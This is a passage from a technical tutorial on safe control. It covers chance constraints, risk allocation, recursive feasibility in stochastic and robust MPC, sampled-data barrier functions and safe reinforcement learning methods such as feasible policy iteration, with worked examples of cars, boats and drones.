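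In a random system, every policy may have some chance of a violation. If so, no policy can meet a limit of zero in every run, but one may still meet a positive limit on the average. Sootla and colleagues concede that almost-sure constraints can be too restrictive for some applications. A designer can also set different limits for different harms, such as zero for collisions with people and a positive limit for battery wear. Sootla and colleagues did not test their method with several constraints at once, and each additional limit would add a variable to the state.

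## Risk limits per step and per trajectory

If random disturbances can push a system past its limits whatever the controller does, the designer can limit the probability of a violation. Such a limit is called a *chance constraint*. A *step limit* applies to each step separately:

P(h(xₜ) > 0) ≤ δ for each t = 1, 2, …, H.

A *trajectory limit* applies to the whole run of H steps:

P(h(xₜ) > 0 for at least one t from 1 to H) ≤ δ.

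The trajectory limit is an expected-cost budget of δ in which the first violation of a run costs 1 and later ones cost nothing.

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, call per-step limits stage-wise and per-trajectory limits mission-wide. They avoid the common term *joint chance constraint* because some authors use it for the whole mission, some for several limits at one step, and some for the steps within an MPC planner's horizon, which is usually shorter than the mission.

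### What a step limit leaves open

A trajectory limit of δ also keeps the risk at every step to at most δ, because any run with a violation at step t has at least one violation. The reverse does not hold, so the step limit is the weaker constraint. For example, if a run has 100 steps, each with a 1% risk of violation, it meets a step limit of 1%, but its risk of at least one violation can exceed 1%.

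| How violations fall across runs | Runs with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 1% |
| Independently at each step | 63% |
| Never twice in one run | 100% |

The middle figure, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, assumes that violations at different steps are independent, which is seldom true in real systems. Chaouach, Fiacchini and Alamo, in *Stochastic model predictive control for linear systems affected by correlated disturbances*, call it unrealistic in general to assume that disturbances are independent over time. A gust of wind, for example, can last for many steps. Even independent disturbances produce correlated violations, because each state depends on the one before it.

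The braking car belongs in the first row. Once it has gone through the wall, it stays on the other side, so the risk for the whole run equals the risk at the last step, and the two limits permit the same policies. For a drone that passes a hundred pillars, the two limits can permit very different policies.

### Dividing the risk among the steps

A trajectory limit is hard to compute with because it depends on the joint distribution of all the states in the run. Designers often replace it with step limits using the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if the risks allowed at each step add up to at most δ, the run meets the trajectory limit. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the total equally among the steps.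 With a total of 1% and 100 steps, each step may have a risk of 0.01%.

If violations are independent, the union bound overstates the risk only slightly. For 100 steps with a risk of 0.01% each, it gives 1%, and the true risk is 0.995%. It overstates the risk much more if violations cluster in the same runs, because the sum counts a run once for every step it spends in violation. Suppose the car has a 0.5% chance of meeting ice, in which case it goes through the wall at step 8 of 100 and stays in violation. The true risk is 0.5%, well within a limit of 1%. But each of the 93 steps from the eighth onwards has a risk of 0.5%, which adds up to 46.5%, so the union bound rejects the plan.

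An unequal division can help when the danger is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose a robot's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If each of 100 steps is allowed a risk of 0.01%, the robot's path must stay 37 cm away from any obstacle beside it. If the robot has to pass one obstacle with at most 25 cm of clearance, no path meets this limit. The designer can instead allow that step a risk of 0.9% and divide the remaining 0.1% among the other 99 steps. The robot then needs 24 cm of clearance at that obstacle and 43 cm elsewhere, which is easy in open space. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) lets the planner choose the division while the system runs.

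No way of dividing the allowed risk among steps would make the car's plan feasible, because each of its 93 steps needs a risk allowance of 0.5%. Reallocating the risk recovers what an equal split loses, but it cannot correct the double counting.

### What a longer mission does

Let Vₙ(x) be the highest probability, over all policies, that the system stays acceptable now and for the next n steps. V₀(x) is 1 if h(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the rest follow from

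Vₙ₊₁(x) = V₀(x) × max E[Vₙ(x′)] over all actions.

This is the elimination procedure for C(n) with probabilities in place of yes-or-no answers. A trajectory limit of δ over n steps can be met from exactly those states where Vₙ(x) ≥ 1 − δ. For a fixed δ, this initially feasible region shrinks or stays the same as n grows, just as C(n) does.

Suppose that in every acceptable state, every action carries at least a 0.1% risk of a violation at the next step. Then Vₙ is at most 0.999ⁿ. A 1% limit on total risk therefore allows at most ten steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is at most 37%.

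As n grows, this bound falls to zero. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so in many systems it creates such a minimum risk everywhere. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero. No policy can then meet a risk limit below 100% over an endless trajectory, whatever the starting state, which is why step limits are popular for systems that never stop. The assumptions fail if the system can withdraw from danger. For example, a parked car stays safe forever if noise affects it only while it moves.

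Applying the trajectory limit only over the planner's horizon avoids the impossibility but brings back the pump controller's problem, because each new plan starts with a full allowance of risk.

### Why the next plan may not exist

A planner with a chance constraint calculates probabilities from the present state, and the next measurement changes them. Suppose the constraint allows a 10% risk of violation at each step, and a plan leads to a violation at step 2 only if the first disturbance is bad, which has a probability of 10%. The constraint allows this plan. After the first step, the probability of violation becomes 100% in a tenth of the cases and 0% in the rest. When it is 100%, no action can bring it down to 10%, so the planner has no solution.

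The shifted plan works without disturbances because the system arrives where the planner predicted. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) points out that when there are disturbances, the probability of constraint violation can change between steps even if the control law stays the same.

### Terminal sets and first-step constraints under noise

Korda and colleagues give two fixes for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Both use a stricter, conditional step limit, which requires the risk at the next step to be at most δ from every state the system can reach. This limit rules out the plan in the example above because one of the two possible states after the first step has a risk of 100%.

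The first repair adds a terminal set. The plan must meet the conditional limit at each predicted step for all disturbances that could come before that step. It must also end in the terminal set, where a fixed feedback law can keep meeting the limit for all disturbances. The shifted plan then remains valid whichever disturbance occurs. Köhler and Geuss (2023) call this approach robust-stochastic, because the planner uses probabilities for only one step and prepares for the worst case at the others.

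The other repair constrains only the first predicted state, which must lie in the largest set where every state has an action that meets the conditional limit and keeps the next state in the set under every possible disturbance. Korda and colleagues prove that the planner then has a solution from exactly the states in this set, and that no admissible policy could have a larger feasible set. This holds only for the conditional limit. Under the ordinary step limit, which averages over the states reached, more states may be feasible.

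As in the noise-free case, the designer can simplify the later inputs without losing any starting states. The first-step set takes substantially more work to compute than the terminal set, but both computations happen before the system runs. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (Lorenzen, Allgöwer and colleagues, 2014) also uses a first-step constraint to guarantee a feasible plan at every step, and treats stability as a separate problem.

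Korda and colleagues tested the first-step version in a 10,000-step simulation in which one of the system's two state variables had to stay at or above zero. The cost is relative to that of a controller that ignores the constraint.

| Allowed risk per step | Violations in 10,000 steps | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.23 |
| 10% | 992 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 1,983 | 1.73 |
| 30% | 2,942 | 1.29 |
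| 40% | 3,916 | 1.07 |
| No constraint | 4,920 | 1.00 |

The controller used nearly all the risk it was allowed, and even a 10% allowance cut the cost by almost three quarters. A per-step limit is weak over a long run, as the 992 violations show. That many violations would be tolerable for a slightly cold room but not for collisions.

### Relaxing the limits from the measured state

With unbounded noise, a single disturbance can move the system to a state where no action meets the risk limit. Some planners then plan as if the system were in a different state where a solution exists, such as the one the previous plan predicted.

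Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that this ignores the measurement just when it matters. A driver with a puncture gains nothing from knowing that punctures were unlikely when the journey began. They also find the practice inconsistent, because the planner can later accept a state it would have rejected at the start, merely by substituting another state for it.

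Their planner always starts from the measured state. If it cannot meet the state and input limits, it enlarges those limits by a factor that a penalty in the objective keeps small. They prove that the planner always has a solution and that, in expectation, the need to enlarge the limits disappears over time. Until then, the chance constraint holds only for the enlarged limits, which provide less safety than the original ones.

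The guarantee they criticise still holds on average over all runs from the same starting state, including those with a puncture. The operator of a large fleet may care about that average, but a driver at the roadside needs a plan for the present state. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) also updates the predicted constraints with current knowledge at every step and combines this with a maximal admissible set for probabilistic constraints.

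### Counting past violations

The conditional step limit wastes some of the allowed risk because, when a violation is impossible at one step, the controller cannot use that step's risk at another. *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation* (Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2013) therefore limits the share of steps with a violation over time.

In the simplest version, the controller counts the violations v in the s steps so far. If the target share is ξ, the risk it may take at the next step is

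max{ξs − v + ξ, α}.

The first term is the largest risk that keeps the expected share after the next step at or below ξ. The second, α, is a fallback no larger than ξ, which applies when there have been too many violations. With ξ = 10% and α = 5%, the formula gives these values after 45 steps:

| Violations so far | Share so far | Risk allowed at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | any |
| 4 | 8.9% | 60% |
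| 5 | 11.1% | 5% |

Under every possible disturbance, the next state must also lie in a set where the controller can always meet the fallback limit, which keeps the planning problem feasible. A refined version lets the system move into larger sets when the unused allowance can cover the worst violations that could occur on the way back.

The share can still rise above ξ by chance. Korda and colleagues prove that it then returns to ξ with probability one, either after finitely many steps or in the limit. If α is below ξ, they also bound the expected time this takes. For example, after seven violations in 45 steps, the share returns to 10% within 52 steps on average. If α equals ξ, the bound becomes infinite. A smaller α shortens this time but restricts the controller more until the share returns.

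The counter resembles the remaining budget that Sootla and colleagues include in the state, except that the counter grows by ξ at every step. The designer can also give recent violations more weight, or add up the sizes of violations instead of counting them. The scheme suits harms that add up and from which the system recovers. Korda and colleagues mention climate control in buildings, where comfort rules may allow a certain number of degree-hours outside the temperature range each year.

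### Computing the risk of a whole trajectory

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and produces an action for every state and time. Because the controller does not need to replan during the run, it cannot reach a point where it fails to find a plan. A trajectory limit complicates the calculation because the best action may depend on whether a violation has already occurred.

Wang and Gros solve this by adding a whole function to the state, which records how likely the system is to have reached each position without a violation. Their method is exact but very demanding, and they illustrate it only on a two-step example. Schmid and colleagues need a single extra number b, which is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The probability that b is still 1 at the end is the probability that the whole run was safe. Their algorithm minimises

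expected cost − λ × P(b = 1 at the end)

and searches for the smallest λ that gives the required safety. If no single policy gives exactly that level, the controller draws one of two policies at random before the run. Two policies with safety levels of 85% and 95%, chosen equally often, give 90%.

They compared this with an earlier method by Ono and colleagues that uses the union bound. In one task, a unicycle had 20 steps to approach a target under random disturbances while avoiding a restricted area. They ran this task with two layouts, and in the second, the restricted area covered the states with the best objective values. In another task, a fishery had to keep at least 13 units of fish in a reservoir for 100 steps while catching as much as possible.

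| Task | Required safety | Exact trajectory risk | Summed step risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first layout | 90% | cost 7,260 | cost 7,580 |
| Unicycle, second layout | 60% | cost 4,122 | cost 5,822 |
| Unicycle, second layout | 10% | cost 1,522 | cost 4,113 |
| Fishery | 75% | catch 130.13 | catch 121.69 |

In the first and last rows, Schmid and colleagues helped the rival method by choosing its penalty using the exact risk. With the union bound alone, the fishery problem had no solution. At 10% safety, judging the rival method's policies by the exact risk would have cut their cost from 4,113 to 3,330. The rest of the gap comes from the policies themselves, because the rival method penalizes every unsafe step, while the exact method penalizes only the first.

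The largest gains are at safety levels that few designers would accept. The error from the union bound vanishes as the requirement approaches 100% if complete safety is attainable, but otherwise using the bound can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose one policy has a 10% risk of entering the unsafe area at the first of three steps and staying there, and another has a 20% risk at the last step only. Adding the step risks gives 30% for the first policy, because the same 10% is counted at all three steps, and 20% for the second. At equal cost, the rival method therefore chooses the second policy, which is more dangerous, however heavily it penalizes risk.

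### Policies that give up

A drawback of exact policies is that they ignore safety after the first violation, when b is 0 and safety no longer affects the objective. The unicycle, for example, then drives straight on through the restricted area. In the fishery, when the risk of collapse is high, the policy catches all the remaining fish. An exact policy can even cause an avoidable violation if doing so barely worsens the objective and the risk limit allows it.

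In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) remove this incentive by counting only the cost of safe runs. They argue that the fuel an aircraft saves by crashing is irrelevant to the airline. In their smallest example, one action costs nothing and always fails, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required safety is 25%. Under the usual objective, the best policy picks each action half the time, which meets the requirement at an expected cost of 0.5. Under the new objective, the failing action saves nothing, so always picking the other action, with a safety of 50%, is just as good as mixing the two.

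In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost of the successful ones was 21.8 under the usual objective and 19.7 under the new one. Under the usual objective, the robot abandoned some deliveries and took a long, safe route on the others. The new objective allows high costs in failed runs. It also requires the accumulated cost as an extra state variable, which enlarges the grid that dynamic programming has to cover.

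## Disturbances and motion between time steps

If every disturbance stays within a known limit, a designer can rule out violations instead of only limiting their probability. A plan must then satisfy the safety constraint under every disturbance within that limit. Applying the constraint over more time steps can exclude states from which the system could stay safe forever, because many planners predict as if the controller would never react to later measurements.

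### A plan that ignores later measurements

Suppose x is the position of a boat across a channel, with

x′ = x + u + w.

The boat must stay within |x| ≤ 1. The engine can move it by |u| ≤ 0.2 per step and the wind by |w| ≤ 0.1, and the controller picks u before w is measured. From any position in the channel, the controller can keep the boat safe forever by moving it 0.2 towards the centre at each step, or less if the centre is closer. The wind then moves the boat by at most 0.1, so it is never more than 0.9 from the centre after the first step. The maximum safe set X* is therefore the interval from −1 to 1.

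Now let a planner choose a fixed sequence of n actions. Let zₖ be the position it predicts for step k without wind. The wind may push the same way every time, so the real position can be anywhere within 0.1k of zₖ. The plan must therefore satisfy

|zₖ| ≤ 1 − 0.1k for k = 1, 2, …, n.

At step 10 only zₖ = 0 meets this condition, and at step 11 no value does. For horizons from 1 to 10, the planner has a plan from every position in the channel and again after every step, so the initially feasible region I and the endlessly feasible region E both equal X*. For horizons of 11 or more, both regions are empty.

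The containment theorem still holds because it compares constraints that permit every policy meeting the task constraint. A planner restricted to fixed action sequences cannot use policies that respond to measurements, including the one that keeps the boat safe.

With |w| ≤ 0.3, the wind is stronger than the engine, so no policy can keep the boat in the channel forever, and the planner has no plan of four or more steps. An engineer who knows only that no long plan exists can't tell whether the boat is in danger or the planner doesn't account for the boat's ability to steer.

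Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, plots the predictions for the same equation with |w| ≤ 1 and compares this kind of planner to a careless man crossing the street. Diehl, in *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, uses the example of a car taking a corner. The planned path passes so close to the corner that disturbances would often make the car crash. The middle of the set of positions that disturbances could produce therefore has to keep some distance from the corner. If the planner ignores the driver's future steering, this distance grows with the time the car takes to reach the corner.

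### Plans that contain feedback

*Min-max feedback MPC* plans a separate action for each disturbance that could have occurred by then, and prepares for the worst case. The elimination procedure for C(n) changes accordingly:

R(0) contains every state x with h(x) ≤ 0.

R(n + 1) contains every state x in R(0) that has an action u with f(x, u, w) in R(n) for every permitted w.

For the boat, R(1) equals R(0), so the procedure stops after one round and every horizon gives the whole channel.

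This method is exact, but the number of planned actions grows quickly. For a linear system like the boat, the planner only has to consider the strongest wind in each direction, which doubles the number of cases at every step. An 11-step plan then contains 2,047 actions instead of 11. With three independent disturbances, there are eight extreme combinations per step, and the eleventh step alone needs over a billion actions. Raković calls this form of planning clearly intractable. Mayne (2015) writes in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that optimising over arbitrary feedback functions is too complex, so designers often use a formula with a limited set of adjustable numbers.

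*Tube MPC* usually takes the formula

uₖ = vₖ + K(xₖ − zₖ),

where z is the path without disturbances, v contains the actions that produce it, and K is a fixed correction factor. The states that disturbances could lead to form a tube around z. With K = −1, the boat's controller cancels each gust at the next step, so the tube stops growing.

| Predicted step | Deviation with fixed actions | Greatest permitted \|zₖ\| | Deviation with K = −1 | Greatest permitted \|zₖ\| |
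|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 1.1 | none | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The corrections can take up to 0.1 of the engine's limit of 0.2, which leaves 0.1 for the planned actions. That is enough for a plan of any length from anywhere in the channel. From x = 1, for example, the boat can move to 0.9 and stay there.

A poor choice of K makes long plans impossible again. With K = −1.5, the controller overcorrects, the deviation grows towards 0.2, and the corrections could require an action of 0.3, which the engine cannot provide. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (2024) optimises the correction and the terminal set while the system runs, instead of fixing the correction in advance. To save time, it can compute the corrections and the undisturbed path separately.

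The planner can also choose where the undisturbed path starts, rather than starting it at the measured state. Raković's slides include a 2005 paper by Mayne, Seron and Raković that takes this approach. The resulting optimisation problem is about as complex as one in ordinary MPC.

### Preparing for one disturbance at a time

A designer can also leave later disturbances to later plans. This requires a *robust control invariant set*, in which every state has an action that keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. The planner ensures that the next real state will lie in this set, and may predict the rest of the path as if there were no disturbances. For the boat, the set is the whole channel, and the constraint is

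|x₀ + u₀| ≤ 0.9.

As with the earlier one-step constraints, I and E are equal, provided that limits on later predicted states never rule out every plan.

This set is hard to compute. According to *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025), state-of-the-art robust MPC can handle no more than about five state variables, mainly because it relies on a similar set, which the state never leaves under a fixed feedback law. The paper gives a design procedure for *deadbeat* robust MPC, which needs no such set and is no harder to solve than MPC without disturbances. Deadbeat feedback completely removes the effect of a disturbance within a fixed number of steps, as K = −1 does for the boat.

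*Once upon a time step* uses the planner's feasible region as the invariant set. A planner that always has a solution never breaks the task constraint, so the designer only has to ensure that the next problem will have a solution after any single disturbance. The same argument then covers every later step. This requires the feasible region to be robust control invariant, which the designer ensures before the system runs.

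Existing robust MPC methods search for policies that withstand the worst case of every disturbance and model error within the horizon. The published version of *Once upon a time step* (2025) considers only one step, and describes its run-time computation as similar to that of MPC without disturbances. Light computation alone does not show whether the planner accepts as many starting states as the existing robust methods.

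*Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2020) instead tightens the limits around a predicted undisturbed path, using bounds on the effect of the uncertainty. It proves that the real system then meets the constraints, given a suitable terminal set and terminal cost.

### Crossing an obstacle between two safe samples

All these constraints apply only at individual time steps, but a real system also moves between them. In the braking car example, the stopping boundary shifted slightly because the model updates the distance only once per step. The planner can completely miss a collision with a thin obstacle.

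Suppose a drone flies in a straight line at 10 m/s and the planner checks its position every 0.1 s, so the checked positions are 1 m apart. A pole 0.3 m thick stands in the way, centred halfway between two of these positions. The drone is 0.35 m clear of the pole at both, so the plan passes the checks even though its path goes through the pole.

Checking every 0.05 s finds this collision, but still misses one if the pole is halfway between two checks. To catch every head-on collision with this pole, the checks must be less than 0.03 s apart. Even then, they can miss a path that only clips the pole's edge.

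With a larger obstacle, the drone can cut across the edge between checks. If two checks 1 m apart both lie on the edge of a round obstacle of radius 1.5 m, the straight path between them goes 8.6 cm into it. If the checks are 0.5 m apart, the depth is 2.1 cm, about a quarter as much.

*Continuous-Time Line-of-Sight Constrained Trajectory Planning for 6-Degree of Freedom Systems* (2024) notes that widely spaced constraint checks can allow large violations between them, while closer checks require more computation.

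### A margin for the greatest possible change

A designer can keep the checks where they are and require a safety margin at each. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves that the system is safe at all times if this margin is at least

(greatest slope of h) × (greatest speed of the state) × (time between samples).

For the drone, h changes by at most 1 m per metre flown, so the margin is 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 m. A controller that needs this margin on both sides cannot take the drone down a corridor less than 2 m wide. Half the margin would be enough here, because every point on the path is within 0.5 m of a point where h is checked. The theorem uses the full metre because it also covers constraints that depend on the action, which can change abruptly when the action does.

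Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, reduce the loss by also using the rate at which h is changing. Let r be this rate at a sample, T the time to the next one, and M ≥ 0 an upper limit on the second derivative of h. After a time τ within this period, h is at most

h + rτ + Mτ²/2.

The controller must choose an action for which

r ≤ −γh/T − MT/2,

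where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. (It is a decay rate here, not a discount factor.) Substituting the largest permitted r into the upper limit gives

(1 − γτ/T)h + Mτ(τ − T)/2.

If h ≤ 0 at the sample and τ lies between 0 and T, neither term is positive, so the system stays safe throughout the period.

Breeden and colleagues measure how much of the safe region a condition gives up by the largest safety margin, −h, at which the controller may no longer let h rise. For their condition this margin is at most MT²/(2γ), so making the period T ten times shorter makes the bound a hundred times smaller. Conditions that only bound how far the state can move lose an amount proportional to T. The table gives the smallest achievable losses for a unicycle avoiding a round obstacle of radius 10.

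| Time between samples | Earlier condition | Improved bound on movement | Bound on the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier condition contains a term that grows exponentially with the period, so it leaves no usable region when the period is 0.1. In another simulation, the unicycle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 wide. It got through with the second-derivative conditions but stopped or failed to pass with the others.

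A smaller margin does not ensure that the controller has a permitted action. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted action exists at every state in the safe set if the period is short enough and some action can always lower h fast enough. At the boundary, some action must be able to lower h at least at some fixed rate.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations. For any chosen enlargement of the safe set, the system stays inside the enlarged set as long as the errors caused by holding the action between samples are small enough. The designer doesn't have to exclude any part of the original safe set, but the system may violate the original task constraint by up to the amount of the enlargement.

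### Adding up the violation along the path

A trajectory constraint can cover the motion between samples without a margin. Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, add a variable y that accumulates violations, for example by

dy/dt = max{0, h(x(t))}², with y = 0 at the start.

The constraint is that y must also be 0 at the end. The squared term is never negative, so y can end at 0 only if there was no violation, except perhaps at isolated moments. If h varies continuously along the path, even those are impossible, because any violation would last for some time.

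This is a cost budget of zero with the sum replaced by an integral. When the drone flies through the middle of the pole, y rises to 0.000225 m²·s, so the planner rejects the path even though the drone is clear of the pole at both checks. Elango and colleagues trace such reformulations to the 1960s and apply theirs to rocket landing and moving obstacles. *Continuous-Time Estimation-Aware Optimal Control of Mobile Sensors for Target Tracking* (2026) uses the same construction for moving sensors.

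A computer still has to evaluate the integral at separate points. If it used only the drone's two original checks, it would find no violation. *Geometrically Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Multicopters* (2021) therefore separates the number of evaluation points from the number of variables the planner optimises. The planner can check the path closely without choosing more actions, but the constraints hold only within a tolerance.

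The optimiser also needs some tolerance. Near a path without violations, the squared term is flat, so its derivatives are zero and give the optimiser no direction, which breaks a standard condition of many optimisation methods. The spacecraft planner in *Optimization-Based Formation Flight on Libration Point Orbits* (2026) therefore allows a small positive total, large enough to affect the optimiser but physically negligible.

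A tolerance on y can allow more depth than its size suggests. If the drone enters an obstacle at 10 m/s and leaves it at the same speed, a tolerance of 0.000001 allows it to go about 2.5 cm deep. Reducing the depth to 2.5 mm requires a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

The exact integral constraint removes none of the safe region over the planned time, because it permits every path that stays acceptable throughout. Tightening h by 2.5 cm to make up for the tolerance removes only a 2.5 cm strip around each obstacle, whereas the margin based on speed alone removes 1 m. The optimiser may lose more of the safe region. Elango and colleagues guarantee that theirs converges to a stationary point of a penalised problem, but that point may violate the constraints even if a safe path exists.

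## Policies that are still learning, and look-ahead shields

A learner can miss a safe path at any point in its training, just as an optimiser can when it stops at a poor solution. A half-trained network may break a constraint that another policy could meet, so its endlessly feasible region, E(π), can be much smaller than the region the constraint could protect.

### The braking car during training

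Yang and colleagues trained policies for the braking car using two networks, one to choose the braking and one to estimate future reward. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. At several points in training, they charted E(π) and I(π), the states where the policy meets the constraint now.

Under the 10-step pointwise constraint, I(π) and E(π) were both small at iteration 10, and fast cars crashed. E(π) was smaller than I(π) because some crashes came after the tenth step. Both regions then grew, and by iteration 10,000 they were close to those of the MPC controller. Under the barrier constraint, the two regions also grew but stayed almost equal. Under the safety-index and reachability constraints, I(π) was already large at iteration 10, while E(π) was far smaller.

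A simple policy shows where these patterns come from. Suppose it always brakes at 5 m/s², half the car's limit, until the car stops. From 10 m/s it needs 10.5 m. With the tutorial's settings, its regions at that speed begin at these distances:

| Constraint | I(π) begins at | E(π) begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 10 steps | 7.8 m | 10.5 m |
| Barrier, k = 0.05, α = 0.1 | 10.1 m | 11.6 m |
| Safety index, p = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 6.3 m | 10.5 m |
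| Reachability | 5.5 m | 10.5 m |

The pointwise constraint checks the policy's own path for ten steps. In that time the car travels 7.75 m and slows to 5 m/s, so the constraint detects some of the crashes that weak braking causes but misses those that happen after the tenth step.

The reachability constraint checks only whether full braking from the next state could keep the car safe. At 7 m the weak policy passes this check because its first step leaves enough room for full braking. But the policy never brakes fully, and it fails the check four steps later. The safety index has the same weakness, with a slightly different boundary.

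The barrier constraint also applies one step ahead, but it limits how much of the margin the policy may use. At 7 m the margin is 2 m, so the policy may use 0.2 m of it in one step. Weak braking uses 0.51 m, so the policy violates the constraint immediately. Yang and colleagues attribute the nearly equal regions to this limit and the small mismatch at iteration 10 to insufficient training.

The limit does not guarantee that the regions match. At 10 m/s, a policy that never brakes passes the barrier check at any distance of 15 m or more, but it keeps no moving car safe. The number of states that pass a one-step check early in training is therefore a poor measure of safety.

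When a policy first fails a one-step check after passing earlier ones, the current state is still in the safe region, provided the region is valid, so another controller could take over and keep the car safe.

### Feasible policy iteration

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the training rule behind these runs in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each round starts with a policy π and has three steps:

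1. The learner computes V(x), the discounted reward that π will earn from each state.
2. It computes a feasibility function F for π, such as the constraint decay function, to find the region X(π) that π keeps safe forever.
3. It builds a new policy. Inside X(π), the policy takes the action with the highest reward plus discounted V, among the actions that keep the next state in X(π). Outside X(π), it takes the action that leads to the lowest F.

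The region never shrinks, because the new policy moves from each state in X(π) to a state in X(π), where every state is acceptable. The rule for states outside the region makes it grow. In the earlier four-state graph, suppose the first policy moves from B to C. Its region contains only A. With γ = 0.9, the decay function is 0 at A and 0.9 at C, so the next policy moves from B to A. The region then contains A and B, which form the maximum safe set.

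The region can also gain states that have no route into the old region. For example, we can add two acceptable states, P and Q, that can each move to the other or to C. If the first policy sends both to C, the decay function is 0.81 at P and Q and 0.9 at C, so the next policy moves back and forth between P and Q, which is safe forever. The undiscounted reachability function would have the same value at P, Q and C, so the learner might never change its choice.

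The theorem requires the equation for F to be a contraction, which avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues prove that after k rounds, the largest error in F is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.99, this bound takes 230 rounds to fall below a tenth of the initial error. They also prove that the reward improves from round to round inside the current region.

These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and exact calculations at every state. They also assume that the states with F ≤ 0 are exactly those that π keeps safe. The discounted reachability function in the unicycle experiment violates this last assumption because it accepts some lost states.

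A neural network meets few of these assumptions. An update meant for one state changes the policy at others too, so a state can drop out of the region. The neural version of the algorithm also treats decay values below 0.1 as safe, so it can miss distant violations. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the growth in the charts, which is an experimental result.

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on twelve tasks. In four control tasks, they started each trained policy from a grid of states that some policy could keep safe. Their algorithm had no violations in these tasks, while every competitor had violations in at least one. Constrained policy optimization, for example, had no violations with a pendulum or a quadrotor but failed from every starting state in a lane-keeping task. In four robot navigation tasks with many more state variables, the new algorithm's violations were close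 to zero.

A safe policy may still never reach its goal. In *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a state the value γᴺ if the policy reaches the goal safely after N steps, −γᴺ if it first causes a violation after N steps, and zero otherwise. The learner then concentrates on states with positive values, which reduced the number of samples it needed. They also state a theorem that this smaller region never shrinks. If circling earns more reward than reaching the goal, the update rule can still produce a policy that circles safely inside the region forever, so the reward has to favour reaching the goal.

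### One policy for reward and safety

An earlier method, *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), put the reachability function into ordinary constrained learning. It was meant to train one policy that earns reward where the system can stay safe and limits the damage elsewhere. Previous learning methods based on reachability were mostly designed to find the safest policy, regardless of performance.

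The learner is not given the set of states X* in advance. Yu and colleagues therefore train another network that gives each state x a penalty weight λ(x). The learner subtracts λ(x) times the policy's worst future value of h from the reward, and raises λ(x) while that worst value is above zero. If some policy can keep the state safe, λ(x) can settle at a finite value. At a lost state, λ(x) rises to a preset cap, and the reward hardly affects the policy there.

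Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy under several assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the policy network must be able to represent a policy that is safe from every starting state in X*. The learning rates must make the value estimates change fastest and the penalty weights slowest. They concede that these conditions may be strict and idealised. They train on the discounted reachability equation, so the learned region can include lost states even after convergence.

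In the first test, an object moved along a line with position and speed limited to ±5 and acceleration to ±0.5. The correct region, X*, was known from a numerical solver. The learned region closely matched X*, while MPC with a barrier constraint had a smaller region.

In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 m high. The reachability policy followed the circle accurately within these limits and finished training with no violations. The barrier version was also safe, but it moved only horizontally because its hand-chosen barrier classified the whole permitted area as unsafe whenever the quadrotor was climbing or descending at 1 m/s. In navigation tasks with distance sensors, the reachability method had the fewest violations of the methods tested.

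These results describe policies after training. Yu and colleagues note that their learner explores the boundary of the safe region, which causes more violations early in training. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but may damage a real quadrotor.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts the method to random systems by estimating how likely a policy is to reach a violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the same definitions of safe regions to learn from existing data that contain few violations, so the learner does not have to cause new ones. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) keeps the 2022 formulation but represents the policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. Finding the largest feasible set, which *Hamilton-Jacobi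 Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* identifies as the main difficulty, remains hard.

### Shields with a limited look-ahead

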